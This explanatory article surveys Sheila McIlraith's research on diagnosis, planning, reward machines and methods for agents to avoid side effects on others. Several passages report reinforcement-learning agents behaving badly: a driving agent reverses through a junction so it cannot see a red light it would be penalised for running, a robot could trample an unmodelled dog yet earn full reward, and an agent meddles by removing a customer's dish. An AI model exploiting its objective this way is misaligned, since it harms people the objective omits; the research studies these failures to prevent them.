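# Sheila McIlraith on reward machines, side effects and extreme AI risk

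## Who is Sheila McIlraith, and what did she work on before AI safety?

Sheila McIlraith is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Toronto. She studies sequential decision making, which means choosing a series of actions where each one changes what the agent can do next. Before working on AI safety, she spent more than two decades researching how to diagnose faulty machines, combine web services, and automate planning. Much of her safety work reuses tools from that research.

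McIlraith received her PhD from the University of Toronto in 1997. She worked there with the logician Raymond Reiter, co-wrote a 1992 paper with him on testing hypotheses, and later contributed a chapter to a book in his honour. According to *Sheila McIlraith*, a profile from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC), she then spent a postdoctoral year jointly at Stanford University and Xerox's research centre, PARC, and six years as a research scientist at Stanford before joining the Toronto faculty. The field's two main professional societies made her a fellow, AAAI in 2011 and the ACM in 2019, and CAIAC gave her its lifetime achievement award in 2024.

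Her paper prizes roughly follow the phases of her career. In 2011 she and her co-authors won a ten-year award for early work on Semantic Web services. In 2022 the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) honoured a planning paper from 2012, and in 2023 her group won a journal prize for its paper on reward machines, a way of specifying a learning agent's task. Six of her doctoral students have won ICAPS dissertation awards. She has also co-chaired the programmes of several large conferences, including AAAI's in 2018, and served as president of KR Inc., the foundation behind the main conference on knowledge representation. She now sits on AI policy bodies and co-leads an ethics teaching programme at Toronto.

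### Planning, learning and temporal logic

Symbolic planning is one of two traditions in AI that deal with choosing actions. The program starts with an explicit description of what each action requires and changes, and computes a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For example, posting a letter requires a stamp and an address, and afterwards the letter is in the box and no longer in the agent's hand. Given enough such descriptions, the planner can work out a whole errand before the agent acts.

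Reinforcement learning (RL) starts without those descriptions. The agent learns how to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Its value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from each state when it follows that policy:

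V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Many ordinary tasks don't meet this condition. For example, if a robot should be rewarded for reaching the office only when it has already been to the kitchen, the reward is non-Markovian because it also depends on what happened earlier.

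Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about order and time. A household rule in LTL might look like this:

□(stove_on → (¬leave U stove_off))

The box □ means "always", the arrow means "if … then", the hooked dash ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula therefore reads "always, if the stove is on, then I do not leave until the stove is off". The "until" also requires that the stove does go off at some point, so somebody who sits beside a burning stove forever has broken the rule. Another common symbol, the diamond ◇, means "eventually". Logicians first defined LTL over endless runs of events. Planning tasks usually end, so researchers often use a version called LTLf for them, which has the same symbols but applies to finite sequences.

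### From "what is wrong" to "what happened"

McIlraith's doctoral research was about diagnosing faults in machines. Reiter had published the standard logical account of diagnosis in 1987. It starts with a description of how a system normally behaves, a list of its components and an observation that conflicts with the description. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty, makes the observation consistent with the description. The account covers only a single state of the system, so it cannot represent earlier events, such as someone dropping the machine.

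In *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving*, McIlraith used the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about action and change, to represent time. A situation is a snapshot of the world, and the term do(a, s) names the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Properties that can change between situations, such as whether a flashlight is on, are called fluents. Each fluent has one axiom giving the conditions under which it holds after an action. The flashlight is on after an action exactly if the action turned it on, or if it was already on and the action did not turn it off. The second condition removes the need to list every action that does not affect the flashlight.

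McIlraith's running example is a flashlight with a battery, a bulb and a connection. It is switched on but gives no light. The question of what is wrong has seven answers, one for each possible combination of faulty parts. McIlraith's new question was what happened. If everything worked at the start, any one of five events would explain the darkness: someone turned the flashlight off, opened it, dropped it, soaked it or crushed the bulb. She called such an answer an explanatory diagnosis and defined it as a sequence of actions, each possible when it occurs, after which the observation must follow. Replacing "observation" with "goal" gives the definition of a plan, and McIlraith herself concluded that finding an explanation of the past is a planning problem.

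Indirect effects make such descriptions hard to write. *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (McIlraith, 1997) gives the example of a power plant where water enters a header, a feed pipe for the boiler, whenever the power supply and the pump both work and the pump is on. If someone turns on the pump, this rule and the requirement to change as little as possible logically allow three outcomes: water flows, the pump has just broken, or the power supply has just broken. An engineer would mean only the first. McIlraith's remedy was to read the rule as causal, running only from the pump to the water, and to compile it automatically into the axioms for each fluent. The procedure works only for theories whose chains of causes contain no loops.

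For some years the link between diagnosis and planning was mostly a matter of definitions, but it became a practical method as planning programs improved. In *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited*, Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2010) gave diagnosis problems to off-the-shelf planners and reported better benchmark performance than a leading purpose-built diagnosis engine. A few years later, *Diagnostic Problem Solving via Planning with Ontic and Epistemic Goals*, by Baier, Mombourquette and McIlraith, argued that the diagnosis itself often matters less than people assume. Someone whose flashlight has died might change the batteries, close it and see light, but still not know whether the old batteries were dead, because reassembling the flashlight may have fixed a loose connection. That plan had an "ontic" goal, a change in the world. Finding out which part had failed would be an "epistemic" goal,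 a change in what someone knows, and would need a different plan. The paper gives a translation that lets ordinary planners handle both kinds of goal.

### Web services and the traveller's constraints

At Stanford, McIlraith applied the same logic to the web. McIlraith, Son and Zeng (2001), in *Semantic Web Services*, observed that web pages were designed for human readers. A program for booking flights had to pick the information out of the page layout, and it failed whenever the layout changed. They proposed that each service carry a machine-readable description of what it offers, what input it needs and how it changes the world. A program could use these descriptions to find and run services, and to combine several of them for a request such as arranging travel to a conference.

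Combining services is the hard part, and it resembles planning. Most people book travel in roughly the same way but with different constraints, so McIlraith and Son (2002), in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, wrote the common procedure once instead of planning every trip from scratch. They used Golog, a programming language developed at Toronto on top of the situation calculus. A Golog program can contain the usual sequences, loops and conditionals, but it can also leave open which action to take and which arguments to use. The interpreter makes those choices by reasoning about what each one would lead to.

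Golog already checked whether each action was possible, and McIlraith and Son extended it to check whether the action was also desirable for the user. Marielle, the traveller in their example, wants a plane ticket only if the drive would take more than three hours, and she has to be home on certain dates. The interpreter turned these constraints into conditions on individual actions, so it never explored a booking that broke them. This avoided much of the search that would have been wasted by filtering finished plans. The program ran information services for real, since checking a timetable changes nothing, but it only simulated purchases until it had a complete sequence to execute.

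The constraints in this system were hard, meaning a plan had to meet all of them to be valid. McIlraith and Son left softer preferences and certain constraints about time to later work.

McIlraith did that work later, at Toronto, much of it with Jorge Baier and Fahiem Bacchus. A classical goal describes only the final state, while a temporally extended goal describes the whole course of events, as in "water the plants every day and never let the cat out". A temporally extended preference has the same form, but a plan that ignores it is still valid, only worse. Planners get their speed from heuristics that estimate the distance to a final state, and these heuristics don't cover conditions on the whole history. Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith therefore translated each temporal formula into a finite automaton, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The current stage becomes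 one more fact in the planning problem. A plan satisfies the formula if the automaton finishes in an accepting stage, so the condition on the whole history becomes a condition on the last state, and the usual heuristics apply again. For preferences, the planner keeps searching for better plans after it finds the first one. Reward machines use the same technique, with rewards attached to the automaton.

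### Plans for actions that may go wrong

All of this is simpler when actions have predictable outcomes. In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, an action has several possible outcomes, which the planner knows in advance, but the agent sees which one occurred only after acting. A fixed sequence of steps is no longer enough, so the solution has to be a policy, and one has to decide what that policy must guarantee.

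Christian Muise, then at Toronto, took this up with McIlraith and J. Christopher Beck in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance*, the 2012 paper that later won the ICAPS award. The paper uses three levels of guarantee that earlier researchers had defined. A weak plan reaches the goal if its actions happen to have the right outcomes. A strong plan covers every outcome and never visits the same state twice, which limits the number of steps. Often no strong plan exists, as with opening a jammed door that gives way only on some attempts. A strong cyclic plan falls between the two. It may revisit states, but it can still get to the goal from every state it reaches. Such a plan eventually succeeds if the world is fair, meaning that an action repeated often enough will produce each of its possible outcomes. Their planner, PRP, looks for strong cyclic plans.

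The paper's running example is a car that has to cross a triangular road network. Any drive between two towns may cause a flat tyre, and only some towns have a spare. The direct route can leave the car stranded, while a longer route is safe because every town along it has a spare.

PRP first treats the agent as if it could choose the outcome of each action. This gives an ordinary planning problem, and a fast classical planner finds a weak plan for it. PRP then goes through the outcomes the plan does not cover and makes a new plan for each state the policy cannot yet handle.

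PRP kept less of each state than earlier planners, which stored rules for complete states, including where the car was, whether its tyre was intact and which towns had spares. PRP works backwards from the goal, a procedure called regression. It takes the condition that must hold after an action, removes whatever the action brings about, and adds whatever the action requires. For the last leg of the trip, it removes the goal "car at destination", because driving there achieves it, and adds "car in the neighbouring town" and "tyre intact". The resulting rule doesn't include spare tyres elsewhere, so it applies in every state where those two facts hold.

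PRP handles dead ends similarly. When it finds the car stuck with a flat and no spare, it removes the irrelevant facts from that state and finds the actions that could lead there in one step. It then bans those actions wherever the same conditions hold and starts over.

In the tests, PRP solved 378 of 415 problems or showed that they had no strong cyclic plan, compared with 289 for FIP, the best earlier planner. A more direct test of the idea added up to five meaningless variables to a block-stacking problem, and every action flipped them at random. The normal version of PRP solved 130 of 150 problems, while a version that kept full states solved 85. The 20 problems that the normal version didn't solve were too large to load. This test isolates the cause better than the comparison with FIP, because PRP and FIP differed in many ways, but the researchers designed the problems to show the effect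 at its most extreme.

PRP did not keep its lead in every domain. In *PRP Rebooted*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023) collected the benchmarks that researchers had used over the years, 800 problems in 18 domains, and scored each planner by adding up the share of problems it solved in each domain. PRP scored 13.65 out of a possible 18, still ahead of its three rivals, but it solved only a quarter of the problems in a domain called miner and fewer than a tenth in one of the newer tyre domains. Its successor, PR2, scored 17.75. The two planners tie in ten domains, and nearly all of PR2's advantage comes from five where PRP had done badly. The largest contribution came from a new heuristic that penalises actions that might lead to a dead end. Without it, PR2's score fell by 2.8.

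### Synthesis, and planning over beliefs

With Alberto Camacho, McIlraith connected this kind of planning to a problem from computer-aided verification. In LTL synthesis, the input is a formula and the output is a program that makes the formula true whatever its environment does. Camacho, Meghyn Bienvenu and McIlraith describe this as a game between the agent and the environment in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018). In each turn the environment sets the variables it controls, and then the agent sets its own. A strategy wins for the agent if every possible sequence of environment moves yields a run that satisfies the formula. The environment's choice of move is much like the uncertain outcome of an action in FOND planning, so a FOND planner can be used for synthesis. Camacho and McIlraith also studied the reverse problem in a 2019 paper on learning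 interpretable models in LTL. There the input is a set of recorded runs, some that show a behaviour and some that do not, and the program searches for a short formula that tells them apart and that a person can read and check.

In 2015, Muise and McIlraith, with five co-authors, also extended planning to cover what several agents believe. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020) sets out the usual notation, in which B with an agent's name attached means that the agent believes what follows. The operator nests, so one can write that Ann believes that Bob believes the shop is open, which may be true even when the shop is shut and Bob knows it. As *What you get is what you see* (2019) explains, Muise and his co-authors turned each such belief into a plain proposition and gave the actions extra conditional effects that keep the beliefs coherent. A classical planner, which has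 no notion of belief, can then solve the problem. The drawback is that each further level of nesting multiplies the number of propositions. A planner can use this method to aim at a change in someone's beliefs. McIlraith's later work on epistemic side effects deals with changes in belief that nobody requested.

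## What is a reward machine, and how does it help an agent learn?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks how far an agent has got with a task and determines the agent's reward at each step. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, then a doctoral student at Toronto, developed the idea with Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and McIlraith. An ordinary RL agent can't see inside its reward function, so it acts, receives a number, and needs many repetitions to learn what earned it. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) argued that there is little reason to hide the function from the agent, since somebody had to program it. An agent that can see its task has two stages can learn both at once, with less trial and error.

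### The coffee task

The standard example is an office laid out as a grid. A robot moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee when it reaches a coffee machine, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything.

In its simple form, a reward machine has five parts, written ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states that end the task. The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the set of events true at this step, and returns the next machine state. The reward function δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns a number. A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) determines which named events are true when the agent takes action a in environment state s and reaches state s′.

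The coffee task needs two ordinary machine states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee":

| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the robot steps from the corridor into the office. The step earns 1 if the robot collected coffee earlier and 0 if it didn't. No function of the position s, action a and next position s′ alone can return both numbers, so the reward is non-Markovian. Now let the agent's state be the pair (s, u), where u is the machine state. Given the pair, the same step always earns the same reward. The next pair also depends only on the current pair and the action, because s′ depends on s and a as before, and the new machine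 state is δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The task is therefore an ordinary MDP over pairs, and any standard RL algorithm can solve it. However, the state space is larger. A 12-by-9 office has 108 positions, so with two machine states before the task ends, there are 216 pairs.

For this one task, a programmer could have added "holding coffee" to the robot's state. A reward machine is a general way to do that. It works for any reward that depends on patterns in past events that regular expressions can describe, including sequences, loops, steps that can be done in either order, and prohibitions. It can't count without limit, so it can't check that a robot has returned exactly as many parcels as it took.

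### Learning every stage at once

Most of this work builds on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Running Q-learning on the pairs (s, u) works, but it makes no use of most of what the robot observes. For example, a robot that enters the office without coffee learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee.

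The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate estimate for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

qᵤ(s, a) ← rᵤ + γ max qᵤ′(s′, a′)

The arrow stands for the same partial move, rᵤ is the reward the machine would have given in state u, and u′ is the state it would have entered. When the robot enters the office without coffee, the update for u₁ uses a reward of 1, because the same step with coffee would have completed the task. The robot therefore starts learning the way to the office before it has ever found any coffee. These imagined experiences are valid because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves through the building.

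Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues recast this algorithm as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) in their long journal paper, *Reward Machines* (2020). CRM learns one function that takes the machine state as an input. After every real step, it trains that function on one experience for each machine state. With tables of values, the two algorithms are identical, and both converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantee does not hold with neural networks.

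The journal paper also describes a hierarchical method, HRM, which learns one small policy for each arrow in the machine, such as "get from no coffee to coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. HRM often learns fastest at first, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best overall policy, even with tables. For example, the policy for getting coffee sends the agent to the nearest coffee machine, although a more distant one may be closer to the office and make the whole trip shorter.

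Automatic reward shaping addresses a different difficulty, that the coffee robot receives no reward until it finishes. Andrew Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, for any function Φ of the state, does not change which policies are optimal. Toro Icarte and co-authors compute Φ from the reward machine alone, by treating it as a tiny MDP in which the agent can choose the events. With γ = 0.9, the robot then receives 0.09 for each uneventful step before it has coffee and 0.1 for each one after.

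The agent also receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee. This doesn't make breaking decorations better than wandering forever, which earns 0.09 a step, for a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Both are worth zero under the original reward, and shaping raises them equally.

### Results in simulation

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with the same learners running on plain pairs. In the office, CRM quickly learned optimal behaviour for all four tasks, while HRM improved faster at first but ended with suboptimal behaviour. The gap over plain Q-learning was larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards are rarer, and smaller when the office agent had just one task, because there was less to share. Reward shaping helped CRM and Q-learning in the grids but not in the continuous worlds.

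Two tasks for a simulated running robot with six joints show when each method works. The first was to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps per episode and HRM about six, because HRM ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot. The baseline, a standard algorithm called DDPG, was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The second task, which Toro Icarte and his co-authors designed to favour HRM, was a straight run through several checkpoints, with a large reward only at the last. HRM did best, and CRM was unreliable because imagining other machine states rarely produced a reward.

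Reward machines reduce the experience an agent needs, but learning with them can take more computing time. Learning the four office tasks took plain Q-learning about 3 seconds and CRM about 32. In a world of bouncing balls with ten tasks, the baseline took 3 hours on average, CRM 23 and HRM 37. The extra computing is worthwhile for a physical robot, because every trial takes time and causes wear, but less so where simulated trials are easy to run. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, applied QRM to robots that work from camera images. On long tasks, it learned good policies with a sixth of the training steps that a standard deep Q-network needed.

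### Writing the machine, or learning it

Drawing a reward machine by hand is easy for the coffee task but tedious for larger ones. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) proposed that people write the task in whichever formal language suits them and let software translate it into a reward machine. One of their examples, "If it's night, stay in the shed until daylight", becomes □(night → (in_shed U daylight)) in LTL. Existing programs can turn regular expressions and several variants of LTL into finite automata, a step McIlraith had already used in planning, so the designer only has to attach the rewards. The same learning algorithms then work whichever language the task was written in, and a designer can combine rewards written in different languages.

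The group has also instructed agents in ways that, unlike a reward machine, do not specify the reward itself. LTL2Action, which Pashootan Vaezipoor led in 2021, trains a policy that takes an LTL formula as its instruction and can follow formulas absent from training. Toro Icarte and colleagues conceded that they did not know how to achieve this with reward machines, where the agent learns values for the states of particular machines. Work with León Illanes in 2020 used symbolic plans as high-level instructions, with a planner ordering the steps and the agent learning through RL to carry out each one. In earlier work on LTL advice, the formula only suggests where the agent should explore and does not define the task.

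A program can also learn a reward machine from experience. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) extended their 2019 method for learning one in worlds that the agent sees only in part. In their running example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest machine that reproduces the reward has a single state and the rule "1 for eating a cookie, otherwise 0". It gives the correct reward but is useless to the agent, because it doesn't keep track of where the cookie might be.

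They looked instead for the machine that best narrows down what the agent will observe next. For each machine state u and set of current events σ, let N(u, σ) be the collection of event sets that ever came next in the recorded runs. The program searches for the machine, up to a maximum size, that minimises

Σ log |N(u, σ)|

summed over every step of every run. With the one-state machine, an agent that leaves the hallway for the green room may or may not find a cookie there, so N contains both outcomes. A machine that remembers an empty blue room rules one of them out, and the sum falls. If the machine's state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does, the machine is "perfect", and an optimal policy based on them is optimal for the whole problem.

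The agent explores at random for 200,000 steps, fits a machine, and fits another whenever it sees something the current one ruled out. In three small worlds of this kind, it reached optimal behaviour in one and came close in another, while four deep RL baselines made little progress in any. The comparison favoured the baselines, because the graphs show their best run at each point against the median run of the new method, and they received the event labels too. But the baselines date from 2015 to 2017, and the worlds suit a method that remembers a few discrete facts. The objective can also miss things that matter, as the same paper shows with a button that switches off a force dragging the agent down. Pressing the button changes how likely events are but not which ones are possible, so the search may never reveal that it matters.

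### When the agent is unsure what happened

These methods all assume that the labelling function is correct. In practice, a camera or a classifier does the labelling, and one mistake puts the agent in the wrong machine state for the rest of the episode. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which McIlraith co-authored, explains what goes wrong. Its example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite.

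The naive approach is to accept the detector's best guess. If the robot gives a cell a 60% chance of holding gold, it digs there, records "gold" and leaves for the depot, though it may be carrying pyrite. Keeping a probability for each machine state can also mislead the robot if it treats every dig as independent evidence. Suppose it digs repeatedly in a cell that it gives a 30% chance of holding gold. Its belief that it has gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten, when it should stay at 30% because the same cell either holds gold or doesn't. The paper's solution, temporal dependency modelling (TDM), trains a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history, so that it can learn that repeated looks at the same thing add no information.

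The errors produced dangerous behaviour in the tests. One agent drove a car with only a forward-facing camera and lost reward for running red lights. With naive tracking, it often reversed through the junction so that it couldn't see the light, and it had no way to represent that it might have broken the rule. In a cleaning task, the agent that multiplied independent probabilities often stayed in the foyer while growing more confident that the kitchen was clean. TDM performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test worlds.

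Training requires the true rewards, and outside the toy mining problem the models also learned from 2,000 episodes with correct labels. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from, and in safety work the rare transitions are often accidents. The researchers also tried GPT-4o as an off-the-shelf labeller in the driving world, where it did nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task. But its labels were used only with the two flawed ways of tracking, because TDM needs a model built for the specific machine.

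Other groups have since developed ways to learn the machine from noisy data. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) weight each recorded run by how certain its labels are and search for a machine that explains the more certain runs. Their agents performed about as well as agents with handmade machines. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) handle noise in the rewards instead of the events, using a method first published in 2022.

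### More memory

McIlraith and Klassen have also worked on the counting limit with a group centred on Utrecht. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory where the machine can reach only the top item. In the paper's example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and then leave by exactly the route it came. The machine stacks the agent's moves on the way in and removes them in reverse order on the way out. An ordinary reward machine cannot do this for routes of arbitrary length.

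A stack can make learning much harder, because the agent's state now includes everything on it. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. The paper therefore bases the policy on only the top few items. In the maze, the top item is enough because it determines the next move back, which leaves five cases, including the empty stack. The paper also gives a test for whether this restriction reduces the reward the agent can earn, but the test requires first solving the full problem with a limit on the stack's height.

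### Who supplies the events?

The main objection to reward machines is that somebody still has to choose the events, build a detector for each one and specify the machine. Krug and Neider (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that most standard RL environments don't come with a labelling function to detect events, and that writing one takes expert knowledge of both the environment and the task. They replace named events with formulas over the raw state, so that "in the office" becomes a condition on the robot's coordinates. Their program can also learn the machine, filling in formula templates whenever the machine's predicted rewards turn out wrong. They report matching the results of existing reward machine methods without needing a labelling function.

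This answers the objection when the state is a short list of meaningful numbers. Krug and Neider use only linear arithmetic, and no simple inequality over pixels can identify a coffee cup. For images, a general vision model is the more promising labeller, though it makes the errors that Li and colleagues describe. The objection to specifying the machine by hand has weakened more, since translation and learning both work, at least on small problems. But the learning methods all start from an existing reward signal, so they recover the structure of what somebody decided to reward, including any mistake in that decision.

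### What it does for safety

A reward machine lets a designer state rules about order and time that an ordinary reward function can't express, and people can read those rules before training starts. When a trained agent misbehaves, the reward machine's state also shows which stage of the task the agent was pursuing.

However, a reward machine enforces its rules only through rewards, so a robot's optimal policy may still risk breaking them. In the reward machine for the coffee task, breaking a decoration ends the task with no reward. Suppose the floor is slippery and the short route carries a 30% chance of a breakage, while a safe detour takes five more steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the detour multiplies the value of success by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while the risk multiplies it by 0.7, so the optimal policy takes the short route. A large enough penalty for breakage would change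 that, but the designer then has to decide how large to make it.

Reward machines also don't help with a rule that nobody wrote. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines "in general do not address" objectives that leave out something the designer cares about. The robot avoids decorations because someone defined an event for them and put it in the machine. If a dog were asleep in the corridor and no event covered it, the robot could step on the dog, deliver the coffee and collect the full reward.

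## How can an agent avoid harming people whom its objective does not mention?

One answer is to reward the agent for what other people can still do after it has finished. McIlraith has worked on this since 2021, mostly with Toryn Klassen and Parand Alizadeh Alamdari at Toronto. The approach addresses negative side effects, which are harms that the objective doesn't rule out, as with the dog in the corridor. A designer can't rule out every side effect by hand, because a house contains too many things that a robot should leave alone.

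### Protecting the agent's own options

Earlier researchers tried to derive the missing rules from the tasks an agent might be given later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, pointed out that side effects matter partly because the agent may have another job to do in the same place, and a robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later. They therefore gave the agent a bonus for each possible future task it could still complete.

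The future-task bonus works better than rewarding the agent for keeping its actions reversible. In one gridworld, a small world made of square cells, a box blocks the way, and the agent can't restore the starting position once it has moved the box. An agent rewarded for reversibility therefore has no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, and it does so. The agent with the future-task bonus pushes the box to the side, where it can still move it.

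But the bonus also gives the agent a reason to meddle. For example, in a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, no future task can involve that dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and give no credit for preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. With exact calculations, this version caused no side effects or meddling in the four worlds small enough to compute. With a neural network instead, it caused about one side effect per episode in the largest world, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

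Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner developed with colleagues, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ is the value of an action under the i-th of n other reward functions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used just one extra reward function, which a program generated from random exploration. In the task with the most chaotic dynamics, AUP earned 111% of a standard agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another task, AUP removed only a quarter of the standard agent's side effects.

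Both methods protect other people only where their needs match the agent's. A tall robot can still use the salt after putting it on the top shelf, but a shorter person may no longer be able to reach it.

### Counting the effects on others

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) argued that a safe agent must consider other people's wellbeing and their ability to act. In their basic setting, one agent learns and acts, and the others follow fixed policies after it has finished, as when students use a shared kitchen one after another. The agent can't negotiate with them or count on their cooperation. It has a set of possible value functions V for whoever comes next, each with a probability P(V). These can represent different people or different guesses about one person.

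The agent's reward for each step is α₁r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is its ordinary reward. On the last step it becomes

α₁r₁(s, a, s′) + γα₂F(s′)

where F measures how good the final state s′ is for the others. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the agent is an ordinary one that ignores everybody else.

The paper gives three versions of F and illustrates them with six agents who want to play with the same doll. They enter from different places, and the first has to decide where to leave the doll:

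| Version | F(s′) | Where the doll ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) V(s′) | Close to most of the agents |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was, because moving it would hurt one agent |

An agent that considers only its own future leaves the doll at its own door.

The first two versions also reward help that nobody asked for. The third prevents this by giving no credit for making anyone better off than in the initial state s₀. However, it penalizes the agent for losses that would have happened anyway, a problem that Krakovna and colleagues solved with their do-nothing comparison. The agent may also do some damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

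Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected-return version in four kitchen scenarios. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with a simplified form of the method from Krakovna and colleagues. Each entry gives the extra steps for the first agent and then for the next one, and ∞ means that the next agent can't finish its task:

| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
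| Ordinary reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Agent's own future | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' future | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the considerate agent takes one step to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy that the first agent doesn't have, so wiping the kitchen down isn't enough and the agent has to take two steps to disinfect it. In Salt, an agent planning for its own return puts the shaker on the high shelf. In Cookies, the agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

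The results show that it matters whose future the agent considers. The baseline was a simplified version of the method from Krakovna and colleagues that left out the do-nothing comparison, so the results don't show that this method beats the full version. The researchers also designed the scenarios and gave the agent the correct value function for the next cook. They had no method for obtaining realistic value functions, and they warned that wrong ones could lead the agent to do harm.

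The only information one variant needs is which skills the others might want to use and where they can start. In a mail-room example, five agents may later need a key, but some can't enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α₂ = 5, it chooses a room open to four, and with α₂ = 25, it takes the key to the common area, open to all five.

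Other researchers have taken people into account in different ways. Bart Bussmann and co-authors (2019) had the agent estimate another agent's reward by imagining itself in the other's place, which works only if the two want similar things. Yuqing Du and co-authors (2020) rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's control over their surroundings. The assistant doesn't have to guess the person's goal, but it can be rewarded for giving them control over things they don't care about.

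### How much should the agent care?

A workshop example shows what the coefficients do. In Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), a preprint of *Be Considerate*, two agents work at the same time, and each needs the only key to make a box. The first agent maximises its own total reward plus α₂ times the second agent's. Its best policy is always one of these three:

| First agent's policy | Its own reward | Second agent's reward |
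|---|---|---|
| Leave with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Return the key on the way out | −25 | −33 |
| Let the other go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key beats keeping it when

−25 − 33α₂ > −24 − 123α₂, so 90α₂ > 1 and α₂ > 1/90.

Letting the other go first beats returning the key when

−33 − 25α₂ > −25 − 33α₂, so 8α₂ > 8 and α₂ > 1.

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so even a very small coefficient is enough to make the first agent return it. Going second lowers an agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so the combined reward stays at −58. In a related test where the agents worked one after the other, a high coefficient lowered their average reward, because the first agent carried materials that the second could have fetched with no greater loss of reward.

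The right coefficient also depends on the scale of each agent's rewards. If the second agent's rewards were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall to 1/900 and 1/10, although nothing in the workshop had changed. An agent with α₂ = 0.5 would then give up its turn instead of just returning the key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem but have no general solution.

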